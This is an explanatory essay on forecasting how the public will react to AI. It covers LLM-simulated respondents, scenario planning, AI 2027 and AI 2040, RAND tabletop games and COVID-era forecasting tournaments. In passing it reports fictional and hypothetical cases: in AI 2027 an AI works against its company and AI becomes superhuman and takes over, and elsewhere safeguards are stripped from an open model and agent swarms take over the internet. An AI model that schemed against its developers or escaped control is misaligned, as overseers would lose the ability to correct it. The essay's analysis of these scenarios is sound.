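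The predicted effects were too large, by a factor of about two according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. If three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 4 points, and a model predicts 2, 4 and 8, the predictions correlate perfectly with the real effects even though each is twice as large. Such predictions are good enough for choosing a message, but not for deciding whether a campaign is worth its cost.

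The amount of exaggeration varies between studies, so halving every prediction wouldn't reliably correct it. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) repeated 156 psychology experiments on three models and found effects two to three times too large. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, the best simulations exaggerated effects by a median factor of 4.9, and those using only demographics by 8.2.

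The simulated answers vary too little, but that can explain only part of this. Researchers usually express an effect as a multiple of the spread in answers, so shrinking the spread to 70% makes the same change in opinion look 1.4 times as large. The rest is probably because simulated people react too uniformly to whatever the experiment varies, while many real participants would skim the text or not care.

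Models predict overall effects better than they predict differences in how people react. The repeat of 156 experiments reproduced 73–81% of the main effects but only 46–63% of the interactions, where an effect depends on another factor, such as when a warning alarms older workers but not younger ones. Accuracy also varies by subject and region. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes a test on 319 field experiments in which GPT-4 chose the right outcome about 78% of the time, but did worse on studies of gender and studies outside the West.

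### Repairs that need real people

Some faults are fairly easy to correct. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2024) found that language models' survey answers depended heavily on the order and lettering of the options, so careful researchers shuffle them. Researchers can also try several versions of a prompt. Park and colleagues did this with 64 participants and found no difference in accuracy. Consistent results can still be wrong, though. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a study of attitudes to plant-based meat in which three models' simulated samples became good at reproducing their own earlier results but not equally good at reproducing people's.

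Training language models on human data goes further. Centaur learned from people's choices in psychology experiments. SOCRATES, a similar model, came 26% closer to the real distribution of answers in new studies than it did before such training. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly compared such models with other language models and simple guesses. The paper's own simulation beat a statistical model by 12% on unseen questions from surveys like those in its training data. On entirely new questions, its errors were at least a quarter larger than those of either benchmark it was compared with.

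*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* proposes using simulated answers alongside real ones. One way to do this is to survey $n$ people, simulate both them and a much larger group of $N$ people, and estimate the average opinion as

$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{y}_n + b\,(\bar{f}_N - \bar{f}_n) .$$

Here $\bar{y}_n$ is the real people's average answer, $\bar{f}_n$ is the average of their simulated answers, and $\bar{f}_N$ is the simulated average in the larger group. The bracketed term adjusts for how the $n$ people differ by chance from the larger group, and $b$ sets the size of the adjustment. A bias that shifts both simulated averages equally cancels out.

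With the best choice of $b$ and a very large $N$, a pollster can get the same precision with a fraction $r^2$ fewer real people, where $r$ is the correlation between real and simulated answers. If $r$ is 0.2, as Peng and colleagues found, she could interview 960 people instead of 1,000. If $r$ is 0.6, she could interview 640. The method is sound, but it can't be used for a situation that no real person has been in yet.

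### Conditions nobody has lived through

Ashokkumar and colleagues' success with unpublished studies is the best reason to think that simulations could predict responses to something new. However, the participants who read the unfamiliar messages in those studies lived in the same society that the training data describe. A transformative technology would change that society, and people's habits and expectations might change with it. Lucas raised the same problem about economic models.

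Simulations can miss even small changes in public opinion. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) reports that real approval of President Trump fell from 37% in January 2026 to 34% in April, while simulated approval stayed at 46%, close to his real approval at the start of his term. The simulation was nearly right about Democrats, whose views had barely changed, but by April it was off by 19 points for Republicans, who had changed their views more.

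Morris, Leff and Enns tested a different system in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* Its estimate of Trump's approval was within 2.1 points of a real poll, but its estimates on newer or less prominent questions were up to 12.8 points off. The report comes from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has a reason to stress such failures, but the pattern matches what Pew found.

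To test fairly whether a language model can predict how people respond to an upheaval such as the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers would need a capable model whose training data stopped before 2020. A current model would probably be right about whether Americans in March 2020 would stay home without an order, because its training data describe what happened. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) warned that simulated people might replay real events in this way.

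A model that perfectly reproduced survey answers could also mispredict what people do. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, far more people promised to sign a petition than signed one, so a model that matched their answers would have overestimated the signatures. Park and colleagues' results suggest a similar gap between what people say and do, since two hours of people describing themselves did not improve predictions of how they played games with real money.

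In *Frontiers in Making up People*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) distinguishes measuring a vague quantity, such as current support for a candidate, from forecasting a future count, such as votes. Simulations of the public's response to AI would be easier to judge if they forecast counts, such as union membership or applications for retraining, and researchers published the forecasts in advance.

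### Simulated societies

Some researchers simulate many people interacting, using a language model to decide what each person does instead of the fixed rules of a conventional agent-based model. The modeller can describe a new policy in plain English and doesn't have to specify how strongly people will react. Assumptions about their reactions are instead implicit in the language model, where they are much harder to inspect or vary.

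*Conditional Endorsement* (2026) uses simulated adults with different skills to judge Canada's national AI strategy. It also lists earlier simulations, including one of a basic income in a society of more than 10,000 simulated people. These simulations address questions similar to those about AI and jobs, but they are hard to check. Real basic-income trials could provide a partial comparison, although they usually pay some people for a few years, which may change behaviour much less than paying everyone for life. Checking each simulated person separately isn't enough either, because small errors can grow when the simulated people influence each other.

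Too little variety is an especially serious problem here, because a simulation could get the average citizen exactly right and still miss a riot. In the riot example from Granovetter's model, with an average threshold of 25, nearly everyone in a crowd of 100 joins if the thresholds have a standard deviation of 13. If a simulation reproduced 87% of that spread, as Park and colleagues' best method did for survey answers, the standard deviation would fall to 11.3 and the riot would stop at about 2 people. Long simulations may be worse, since characters' behaviour in the crisis study of 2023 could become more alike over time.

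### Simulated experts

Language models can also play the experts who write scenarios. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) had one model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play five specialists discussing Germany's energy system up to 2050. The simulated panel chose 15 factors, such as policy strictness, the pace of permits and public acceptance, and gave each three possible states. It then scored, from −3 to +3, how much each state of one factor helps or hinders each state of another.

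For a possible future $z$, the support for factor $j$ being in state $l$ is the sum of the scores from all the other factors:

$$\theta_{j,l}(z) = \sum_{i \neq j} C_{i \to j}(z_i, l) .$$

A future is consistent if every factor is in its best-supported state. Suppose strict policy gives high use of renewables +2 and medium use 0, while slow permits give them −3 and +1. High use totals −1 and medium use totals +1, so a future with strict policy, slow permits and high use is inconsistent.

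Ross and Ross ran this system 10,000 times with random disturbances. The language model then played ten interest groups, including unions, consumers and industry, which chose one path from a shortlist of four. Finally, it played three modelling specialists who turned that path into numbers, such as a carbon price for each period.

The chosen path reaches net-zero emissions, but this isn't a forecast, because the simulated interest groups were instructed to prefer paths that do. The model's treatment of the public is a more serious weakness. Public acceptance rises or falls at random between periods, with probabilities the panel picked, and nothing else affects it. On the chosen path it falls after 2045, just after the carbon price rises, but the timing is a coincidence. A policy's cost can't turn people against it in this model, so the model leaves out the behavioural feedback that a scenario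 about public response most needs.

Ross and Ross published more than 250,000 words of the panel's discussions, so anyone can trace how it arrived at each number. They didn't compare the panel's judgements with those of human experts or with real outcomes. Bickley warns that agreement between simulated experts can hide useful disagreement, and all five specialists on this panel came from the same model. Ross and Ross suggest using different models for different experts, which might help a little. Giving the same task to a panel of German energy specialists would be a better test, without the wait until 2050.

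## How are scenarios and role-playing exercises made?

Ross and Ross used a language model to write scenarios, which people have written by hand since the 1950s. Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, wanted to think through a nuclear war between the superpowers, but he had no data because no such war had happened. He wrote stories about possible wars as if someone in the future were looking back on them, and called these stories scenarios. To write them, he had to decide who would do what, and in what order, which is also the hard part of predicting how people will respond to a technology. Many readers objected to the stories, especially to his suggestion that one side could win, but writers still use his technique of looking back from the future. The Citrini scenario about AI layoffs, as Desmarais (2026) describes it, is a fictional memo from June 2028.

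In France at about the same time, Gaston Berger developed scenarios that instead described futures worth aiming for, to guide public policy.

Scenario planning became famous mostly through its use at the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s most oil companies expected demand to keep growing and oil to stay cheap. Pierre Wack's planning group at Shell asked what the governments of the oil-producing countries would want. Some of these governments were earning more than they could usefully spend, and their oil would eventually run out, so they had good reason to sell less of it at a higher price. In 1972 the group showed Shell's managers a set of scenarios that included a sharp price rise. In October 1973 Arab producers cut their exports, and within months the price of oil had roughly quadrupled.

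Shell did well in the following years, and its planners later said scenarios had helped make it the largest company in the world. Historians and former insiders dispute how much the scenarios helped. Wack wrote in 1985 that the 1972 versions had interested managers without changing what much of the company did. In the early 1980s a team under his colleague Arie de Geus found that scenarios often failed to influence strategy, and blamed how managers made decisions afterwards. Michael Jefferson, a former chief economist at Shell, argued in 2012 that popular accounts had exaggerated the story. The historian Jenny Andersson (2020) sees the scenarios partly as a way for Shell to influence how others thought about the future of oil. Nobody knows how Shell would have done without them, and there is limited evidence that scenarios improve decisions elsewhere.

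### Four stories about the same layoffs

Many planners now build scenarios around two big uncertainties. Suppose a regional government has $100 million to help workers over the next five years, and a tenth of the region's jobs are in call centres and insurance offices. Its planners might work like this:

1. They choose a question that a decision depends on. "What will AI do to us?" is too broad, but "Should we spend the money on retraining?" is about right.
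2. They list the forces that could change the answer, such as how fast firms install AI, who else is hiring, house prices and the rules on benefits. Anything nearly certain, like the date of the next election, goes into every story.
3. They pick two forces that matter a lot and that they can't predict. Here they choose whether laid-off workers can find similar work nearby, and whether the job cuts come from a few big employers or from hundreds of small ones.
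4. They write a story for each of the four combinations.
5. They look for early signs of which story is coming true.

The table gives the four stories in brief.

| | A few big employers cut jobs | Hundreds of small firms cut jobs |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar work nearby** | Angry meetings and a short strike, but most people have new jobs within a year | People change jobs one at a time, and few others notice |
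| **Little similar work** | Protests outside the offices, and candidates who promise to restrict AI | Few protests, but more people on disability benefits and fewer in work |

The two stories in the bottom row draw on the threshing-machine riots and the China shock. They show the problem with spending all the money on retraining, which helps only if employers are hiring. The government might therefore spend half on retraining and hold back the rest. If fewer than half of laid-off workers have found a job at similar pay after six months, it could use the remaining money to support their incomes.

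Planners can choose from 45 possible pairs of uncertainties if the list has ten forces, so two competent teams could easily write different stories. Unemployment and public anger would be a poor pair because they probably rise together, which would make two of the four combinations unlikely. Choosing that pair would also make anger an assumption, when the planners want to know what would cause it. Even with a better pair, the planners have to supply the public's reaction themselves. They can use the method to consider several reactions, but not to find out which is right.

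### One story with dates

A scenario can also be a single detailed timeline. The best-known one about AI is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI systems take over its research and become superhuman during 2027. Planners write four stories to avoid relying on a single prediction, but *AI 2027* was its authors' best guess at the time, and they said their goal was predictive accuracy.

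Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, told the journalist Jasmine Sun how its approach differs from fiction. When he and others tried writing about the future, some described a day in someone's life in 2035, while he started from the present and put dates on events.

Kokotajlo and three colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started over. For 2025 and 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI speeds up AI research in the story, and they warned that their guesses became much less certain. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more fun to read. Their first ending is a race with China, which humanity doesn't survive, according to Semafor's summary.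 They later added a more hopeful ending in which the AI company in the story slows down.

### The public in *AI 2027*

In the story, AI has taken some jobs and created others by late 2026, when 10,000 people protest in Washington. By July 2027, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove, although 10% consider an AI a close friend. In October, a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo warning that OpenBrain's newest model may be working against the company. A huge backlash follows, amplified by Chinese and Russian propaganda bots, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem.

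The White House knows that AI is unpopular, but it is more afraid of losing to China. It offers job training and unemployment insurance, points to the booming stock market and carries on. After the leak, Congress issues subpoenas and the White House sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. It also considers replacing the chief executive, but backs down when the company's employees protest.

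Before the story splits into its two endings, those employees have a more visible effect than the 10,000 people in Washington. Nobody goes on strike, no election changes the course of events, and public opinion matters mainly because it worries politicians. This limited role for the public is an assumption. It could turn out to be right, since elections are too slow to affect events that unfold in weeks, but the authors worked it out much less fully than the technical parts. They published separate background forecasts on subjects such as when AI would automate coding and what goals it might have, but none on how the public would react.

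So far, real Americans seem to dislike AI about as much as the Americans in the story do, but to care about it less. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) reports an NBC News poll in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* describes another 2026 poll, in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, though it had risen more than any other in a year. In Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology*, forecasters expect 11.7% to name it as the top problem in January 2028. That is well below the 20% in *AI 2027*, even though the Metaculus question covers all computer technology and a date three months later.

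### Checking the timeline against events

Putting dates in a scenario lets its authors check it as time passes. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario had AI scoring 85% on a well-known coding test by mid-2025, and the best real score was 74.5%. But OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. That summer, Kokotajlo and his colleagues raised the estimate to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). At 75% of the predicted pace, AI good enough to replace a leading company's human programmers would arrive in mid-2027.

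The authors' forecasts have also moved. When they published the story, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their median dates (the dates that the event was equally likely to come before or after) were later. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that had expected slower progress, reports that the authors moved towards its view during 2025 and back in early 2026. The group had thought the story far-fetched, but a year later many of the specific predictions looked uncomfortably close to what had happened.

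The forecasters call their prediction about public salience, meaning how many people name AI as a top problem, their "biggest predictive error". The survey they had chosen showed no rise. They suspect they picked a poor measure, because AI seems to them a much bigger topic than it was a year earlier. One reader replied that this impression probably reflects the people they talk to. The reader thought most of the public had either never heard about a 2026 incident involving the AI company Hugging Face or had dismissed it as hype.

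The authors also wondered whether to leave salience out of the estimate of pace, since AI doesn't improve faster or slower because the public has noticed it. That is reasonable for predicting when a capability will arrive, at least until public concern leads to new laws. But predicting the human response requires grading salience separately, because if technical progress runs at 75% of the expected pace, a milestone due in 12 months will take 16, while a backlash that depends on a leak or a recession could come early, late or never.

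Since the summer revision, the authors have forecast when milestones would arrive if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible. Their dates deliberately leave out any delay from regulation, so a reader who wants to predict when the milestones will actually arrive has to add a guess about how long politics will delay them.

### A plan written as a story

In July 2026 the same team at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*. Like *AI 2027*, it describes a detailed sequence of events, but it is a recommendation. In the story, superintelligence (AI far better than people at every kind of thinking) would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act together to delay it until 2040. *AI 2040* doesn't claim this will happen, only that it is plausible enough to aim for. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), calls it a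 wish list. That makes it closer to Berger's scenarios than to Kahn's.

This recommendation depends on a prediction about people, because it works only if voters in one country and leaders in both put up with the delay for about a decade. It could still be right even if people are unlikely to follow it. A reader who commented on the announcement thought the story takes too much for granted about politics. By 2028 in the story, political leaders seem to have accepted the AI safety community's view that AI policy and relations with China are inseparable. The reader thought the government might simply take over the AI companies, because politicians facing an unpopular industry compete to offer the simplest solution. The United States' ban on alcohol was an example of such a solution.

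The review *Plan A by AI 2040* describes the narrative it covers as halfway between science fiction and a proposed treaty, and as probably easier to understand and relate to than the real future will be. Most scenarios probably share this weakness. Writers have to give their characters reasons that readers can follow, but real crowds and governments sometimes act for reasons that nobody can reconstruct.

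### Ten endings and a missing backlash

Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) tried to cover many futures at once in *Advanced AI*, a study for the think tank Centre for Future Generations. It gives European policymakers five scenarios with two endings each.

The team began with 25 factors that could affect important decisions and cut them to nine, such as whether AI can speed up its own development and whether countries sign a binding safety agreement. They treated each factor as a yes-or-no question, which gives $2^9 = 512$ possible futures. Then they removed combinations that seemed inconsistent. For example, they thought the United States and China would not enter an all-out AI race unless AI could speed up AI research. Removing the futures that have such a race without that ability eliminates 128 of the 512. They sorted the remaining futures into groups and wrote up the ones that seemed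 most useful.

They also dropped some futures that were plausible but less relevant to policy. Readers therefore can't assume that the ten endings are equally likely, or treat the share that turn out badly as the probability of a bad outcome.

The study warns that many people underestimate how much society might resist AI, but its nine core factors don't include public backlash. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the team wanted factors that were as independent of each other as possible. They left out backlash because it mainly affects later outcomes, such as the chance of a treaty, and job losses because they mainly result from what AI can do. But job losses can cause a backlash, a backlash can lead to a treaty, and a treaty can slow AI and save jobs. Choosing factors for their independence will tend to exclude behavioural feedback like this. The team also defined backlash as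 more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting AI progress shut down completely, although a much smaller and angrier group could probably change the law.

The feedback does appear in at least one of the stories. One ending in *The future of AI*, the Centre for Future Generations' online presentation of the scenarios, begins when researchers remove the safeguards from a powerful model that anyone can download. Hackers use it against shops, delivery networks and local governments. Protests break out in several capitals, and people blame the whole industry, including companies that kept their best models private. In 2028 the United States, the EU and China hastily ban the open publication of large models. The companies with private models then sell protection to small firms, which resent paying for it.

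### Why detail makes a story less likely

Every event that a writer adds to a scenario gives it another way to be wrong. The probability that a whole sequence of events $A_1, \dots, A_n$ happens is

$$P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\cdots P(A_n \mid A_1,\dots,A_{n-1}),$$

where each term is the chance of one step if all the earlier ones have happened. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance, the whole story has a probability of $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%.

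People tend to feel that a more detailed story is more likely, because details make it easier to imagine. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the break would follow. The second group gave the higher probability, although the break alone must be at least as likely as an invasion followed by a break.

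Scenario writers have several decent answers to the objection that detailed scenarios are improbable. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that a future in which nothing unlikely happens is even less likely. Any other future described in the same detail would also have a tiny probability, so it makes more sense to compare detailed scenarios with each other. Earlier steps in a scenario may also make later ones more likely. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a probability of about 60%.

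A story can also be useful without being right in every detail. If it has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, there is a 68% chance that at least eight happen. *AI 2027* argues that being specific revealed connections that would otherwise have been missed, and lets other people check who was right.

These are good reasons to write detailed scenarios, but the probability of a scenario isn't the probability of its ending. In *AI 2027*, the backlash happens after a model behaves suspiciously, someone writes a worried memo, the memo leaks, a newspaper reports it and the public believes the report. If each event has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the whole sequence has a probability of about a third. A cyberattack or mass layoffs could also cause a backlash, so the overall chance of one is higher, and a planner who needs it has to estimate it separately.

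### How the games work

In a tabletop exercise, people play decision makers and work through a scenario. Their choices can surprise the scenario's writer, who would otherwise have to invent every decision.

The AI Futures Project has run its own game more than 30 times, with participants including AI researchers, congressional staff and journalists. According to the project's *About Us*, the game takes four hours, works for 8 to 14 people and starts from the *AI 2027* story's version of April 2027. Most games end with superintelligence. Cyberattacks always occur, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games escalate into a world war. The games helped shape *AI 2027*, and later players start from that story's account of the world, so agreement between the games and the story is weak evidence that either is accurate.

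RAND describes one common format for the exercises in its Infinite Potential programme, in which players act as the US president's most senior security advisers. Someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the meeting. The players work out what a crisis means, discuss options their staff have prepared, and recommend what the president should do. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) explain that each scenario is both an urgent crisis and a sign of a larger change to come.

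Between April 2025 and May 2026, RAND ran 26 games about the effects of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work) on the economy, business and civil society. Each usually had 10 to 16 players and lasted two hours. The players came from the United States, Europe and Asia, and included people who had worked in government, led companies or charities, or studied AI policy. Notetakers filled in a standard template, an internal AI tool combined the notes, and researchers checked the result.

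RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on the economic games describes how players in nearly every game warned that AI could eliminate whole categories of work faster than retraining or unemployment systems could cope. They worried that income tax would bring in less just as more people needed help, and that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist governments. They also found no good way to handle competition with China, because adopting AI faster could worsen unrest at home and slowing down could mean falling behind. RAND recommends that legislators approve emergency payments in advance, to start once job losses pass a set level. It also recommends trials of shorter working weeks and a basic income.

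Seven more games, between June 2025 and April 2026, dealt with unrest. Former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers played the president's security advisers. In the scenario, China runs an online campaign that exploits Americans' anger about AI safety and lost jobs, and then physically attacks AI facilities. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on these games, the players struggled to tell apart protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage in time to respond. They also saw that state and local officials might face the trouble first, without clear information from Washington.

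The findings about officials are more convincing than the findings about the public. Former officials' disagreement over who is behind an attack is a small piece of evidence about how real officials might behave, even if a two-hour limit makes the confusion worse. The players also concluded that the foreign campaign worked mainly because its targets already distrusted the government and AI companies. That may well be right, but it is the players' opinion and not something the games showed, because the targets weren't in the room and the scenario had already stated that the campaign exploited people's grievances. It is similarly unsurprising that players worry about job losses when the scenario starts with a crisis about them.

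### Can officials play the public?

Role-playing can predict some human decisions well. Kesten Green (2002) tested it on six real conflicts, including a pay dispute involving nurses. People who acted out the conflicts reached the real outcome 64% of the time, while game theorists predicted it 37% of the time and people who only read the descriptions predicted it 28% of the time. Role-playing could therefore be a good way to predict how an employer and a union would settle a dispute over AI.

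But those conflicts involved a few parties with fairly clear aims who dealt with each other directly, whereas a public has millions of people who mostly never meet. In Granovetter's model of a riot, whether a riot happens depends on how willingness to join varies across the crowd. A game that gives one player the role of "the public" replaces that variation with one person's decision to riot or not.

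Experts can also bring false beliefs about how people behave to an exercise. Emergency crews often expect crowds to panic, though crowds rarely do. If an official who expects panic plays the public, the public in the game will panic, and the other players may come away more convinced that they should hide bad news.

Designers could fix some of this. They could invite call-centre workers and small-business owners, and have each person react before hearing from the others. They could also run the same game many times, varying one thing, such as whether the government promises payments to people who lose their jobs, and compare the results. That would make the games more like experiments, but players still wouldn't lose a real job or risk a real arrest. Their promises to protest should therefore be discounted in the same way as the promises to sign a petition in Battiston and colleagues' experiment.

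### Rehearsing a revolt

AI companies have started to rehearse for a public backlash. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), which reprints an October 2026 Axios story, reports that senior people at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI disaster. They thought the most likely disaster was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said that its exercises cover many scenarios and don't treat any as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

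In September, Dario Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A technology chief at the security company Expel called this idea "far-fetched", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*.

The October report suggests that the companies are rehearsing mainly for Congress. The executives think serious regulation can't pass now, and they want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. Their planners assume that Democrats would try to act quickly, but that the economy's dependence on AI investment and the models anyone can already download would get in the way. The companies also have reason to worry about their reputation. In March, several AI chief executives told Axios that they feared a movement to ban AI before the 2028 election.

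Who gets the blame could depend on early, inaccurate accounts. The Axios story describes a hacker who allegedly used AI tools, including Chinese models, to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident*, summarising the same story, attributes the attack to "rogue AI agents". Someone who read only that summary might want the government to shut down AI rather than the police to catch the hacker.

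The assumption that a disaster would cause a revolt is plausible but untested. The muted reaction to the Hugging Face incident shows that most people may barely react to an alarming event, though that incident didn't cut off anyone's water or access to savings. The pandemic suggests that people would respond to such a loss by protecting themselves within days, well before Congress could pass a law. They might withdraw cash or abandon services they no longer trusted. A company could learn about these reactions by running its exercise with ordinary bank customers, but the reports mention only executives and planners.

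## How accurate have predictions of social change been?

The AI companies' planners are guessing how the public would behave after a shock. In spring 2020, hundreds of social scientists made similar guesses about the COVID-19 pandemic, which had already begun, and recorded them in a form that others could score. Their predictions were mostly poor, and they are probably the best test so far of whether experts can predict how a society will respond to an upheaval.

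### Two tournaments

The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, invited teams of scientists to forecast 12 monthly measures of American life. Three were life satisfaction, positive emotion and negative emotion. Another three were support for Democrats, support for Republicans, and political polarisation, measured as the gap in approval between the two parties' supporters. The other six measured bias about African Americans, Asian Americans and women's careers, each both by what people openly said and by a test of their quick associations.

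In the first tournament, 86 teams saw data from January 2017 to March 2020 and forecast each month from May 2020 to April 2021. In the second, 120 teams saw data up to September 2020 and forecast the six months from November. They competed against three simple statistical methods:

- **Historical mean**: each measure returns to its past average.
- **Random walk**: each measure starts from its latest value and then drifts by the kind of amounts it drifted before.
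- **Linear regression**: each measure continues along a straight line fitted to a stretch of past data.

In the first tournament they also competed against 802 ordinary Americans, who saw the same data.

To compare measures with different units, the organisers divided each team's average error by the amount the measure used to move in a month:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{average error of the forecast}}{\text{average month-to-month change in the past data}} .$$

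If support for a party usually moved by half a point a month and a team was off by 2 points on average, the team scored 4. Lower scores are better. The scientists' average scores in the first tournament ranged from 1.04 on the easiest measure to 5.92 on the hardest. Scores above 1 aren't surprising, because the usual monthly change was calculated from calm months, while the forecasts covered a pandemic. Comparing the scientists with their rivals is fairer, since both forecast the same months.

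In the first tournament, the scientists beat all three statistical methods on only one of the 12 measures, openly stated bias about women's careers. In the second, they beat all three on five measures, all measures of bias. They were no more accurate than the ordinary Americans on eight measures. For polarisation in the second tournament, extending the past trend in a straight line gave about half the error of the scientists' forecasts.

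Beating all three methods is a hard test, because nobody knows in advance which of them will do best. The scientists did better than the methods' average on three measures in the first tournament and seven in the second. That is a better result, but the methods take only a few minutes to apply. Even when the organisers looked only at the five best forecasts for each measure, a straight-line forecast had the smaller error about half the time.

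Forecasts usually become less accurate further into the future, but in the first tournament they became more accurate. The average score, where lower is better, was 3.16 for the first six months and 2.59 for the last six. The teams had started from the latest figures and expected too little change. Many measures then moved sharply and later drifted back towards normal, so the early forecasts scored worse than the late ones.

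Past data were a poor guide at the start of the pandemic, and newer data improved predictions. Among teams that entered both tournaments, the average score for the same six months fell from 2.54 to 1.99 (lower is better) once they had seen the summer's data. Teams that joined in November did as well as teams that had received feedback on their earlier mistakes, so the new data seem to have mattered more than the practice.

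The more accurate teams used past data. About four in ten forecasts relied only on theory or intuition. Simple statistical models did better than complicated ones. Teams also did better if they mixed disciplines, had published research on the topic or had entered a forecasting tournament before. Confidence was unrelated to accuracy, and teams that considered the likely course of the pandemic did no better than teams that ignored it.

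These advantages were small, and everything the organisers recorded about the teams and their methods explained only about 4% of the variation in accuracy. The subject of the forecast mattered far more, and measures that had varied a lot in the past tended to be harder to predict. Well-measured subjects weren't necessarily easier. The political measures came from reputable national polls but were among the hardest to forecast, and some of the easiest were bias measures collected from volunteers on a website.

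Bias against African Americans was very hard to forecast in the first tournament and much easier in the second. The organisers speculate that the protests after a police officer killed George Floyd in late May 2020 may have changed racial attitudes. If they did, even a perfect theory of how people respond to disease would not have predicted the change.

### Up or down?

Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues (2023) set an easier task in *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists' Judgments*. In April and May 2020, they asked 717 scientists, about 80% of them psychologists, whether various things would rise or fall in the United States. Tossing a coin would give the right answer half the time. The table shows how many of the scientists got the direction right, where reliable data existed.

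| | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 89% | 9% |
| Political polarisation | 73% | |
| Trust in other people | 61% | |
| Charitable giving | 59% | 38% |
| Violent crime | 54% | 65% |
| Traditional values | 50% | |
| Concern about climate change | 42% | |
| Individualism | 35% | |
| Loneliness | 17% | 21% |
| Life satisfaction | 13% | |
| Birth rate | | 54% |
| **Average** | **50.5%** | **35.1%** |

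On average, the scientists did about as well as chance, but they weren't guessing at random. On several questions most of them agreed with each other, and nearly all were right or nearly all were wrong. The study therefore tested about ten shared beliefs, which is too few to show that psychologists always do as badly as chance.

Most of the psychologists expected depression to rise. They were right after six months but wrong after twelve, apparently because depression had fallen below its April 2020 level by then. The April 2020 baseline probably also made their predictions about life satisfaction less accurate. Many Americans were frightened and stuck at home that month, so life satisfaction had room to improve. A psychologist who believed that the pandemic would leave people less satisfied than in 2019 could have been correct and still answered the question wrong.

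Unforeseeable events explain only part of the failure. That autumn, Hutcherson and colleagues asked 270 scientists what had already happened over the previous six months, and they got the direction right 51.9% of the time. Most of the data weren't public yet, so the scientists had to rely mostly on their own impressions. A sample of 394 ordinary Americans had made predictions in the spring, and the evidence strongly favoured no difference between them and the scientists.

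Psychologists also made such judgements in newspapers early in the pandemic. Of 719 statements by 213 psychologists, 47% gave no reason, and only about a fifth of the reasons given referred to research. Grossmann, Hutcherson and Varnum (2023) conclude in *The limits of expert judgment* that telling a policymaker to ask social scientists how people will react would be "bad advice". That goes a bit far. Quick opinions deserve the criticism, but in the tournaments, scientists who had published on a topic and used data did somewhat better than those who hadn't.

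### Predicting your own feelings

Experts can't reliably predict how satisfied people will be in six months, and people may also misjudge their own future happiness. Psychologists call predicting your own feelings affective forecasting. In a 1998 paper, Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and colleagues asked young academics how happy they would be in the years after a decision on tenure (a permanent job). They expected to be much unhappier if they were denied it. But academics who had already been turned down weren't clearly less happy than those who had got tenure.

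Gilbert and Wilson gave two main reasons for this kind of mistake. People overlook how good they are at making the best of things, and they focus on the event and forget what else will fill their days. In a later experiment, students who first thought about how they would spend the days after a football game predicted that the result would affect them less.

The psychologist Linda Levine and her colleagues argued in 2012 that much of the error in people's predictions of their own feelings came from how researchers worded the questions. Researchers might ask someone to predict how unhappy she would be about losing an election, then later ask how happy she was in general. She could be unhappy about the election but happy overall. When Levine's team made clear that both questions were about the event, people predicted much more accurately. Wilson and Gilbert replied that many studies had asked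 matching questions and still found the error. The error is probably real, but smaller than the early studies suggested.

Unemployment seems to be an exception to people's tendency to adapt to bad events within a couple of years. Richard Lucas and colleagues (2004) followed more than 24,000 Germans over 15 years and found that life satisfaction fell when people lost their jobs and, on average, didn't fully recover even after they found new ones. People who dread losing their jobs to AI because they expect to be unhappy for a long time may therefore be predicting quite accurately.

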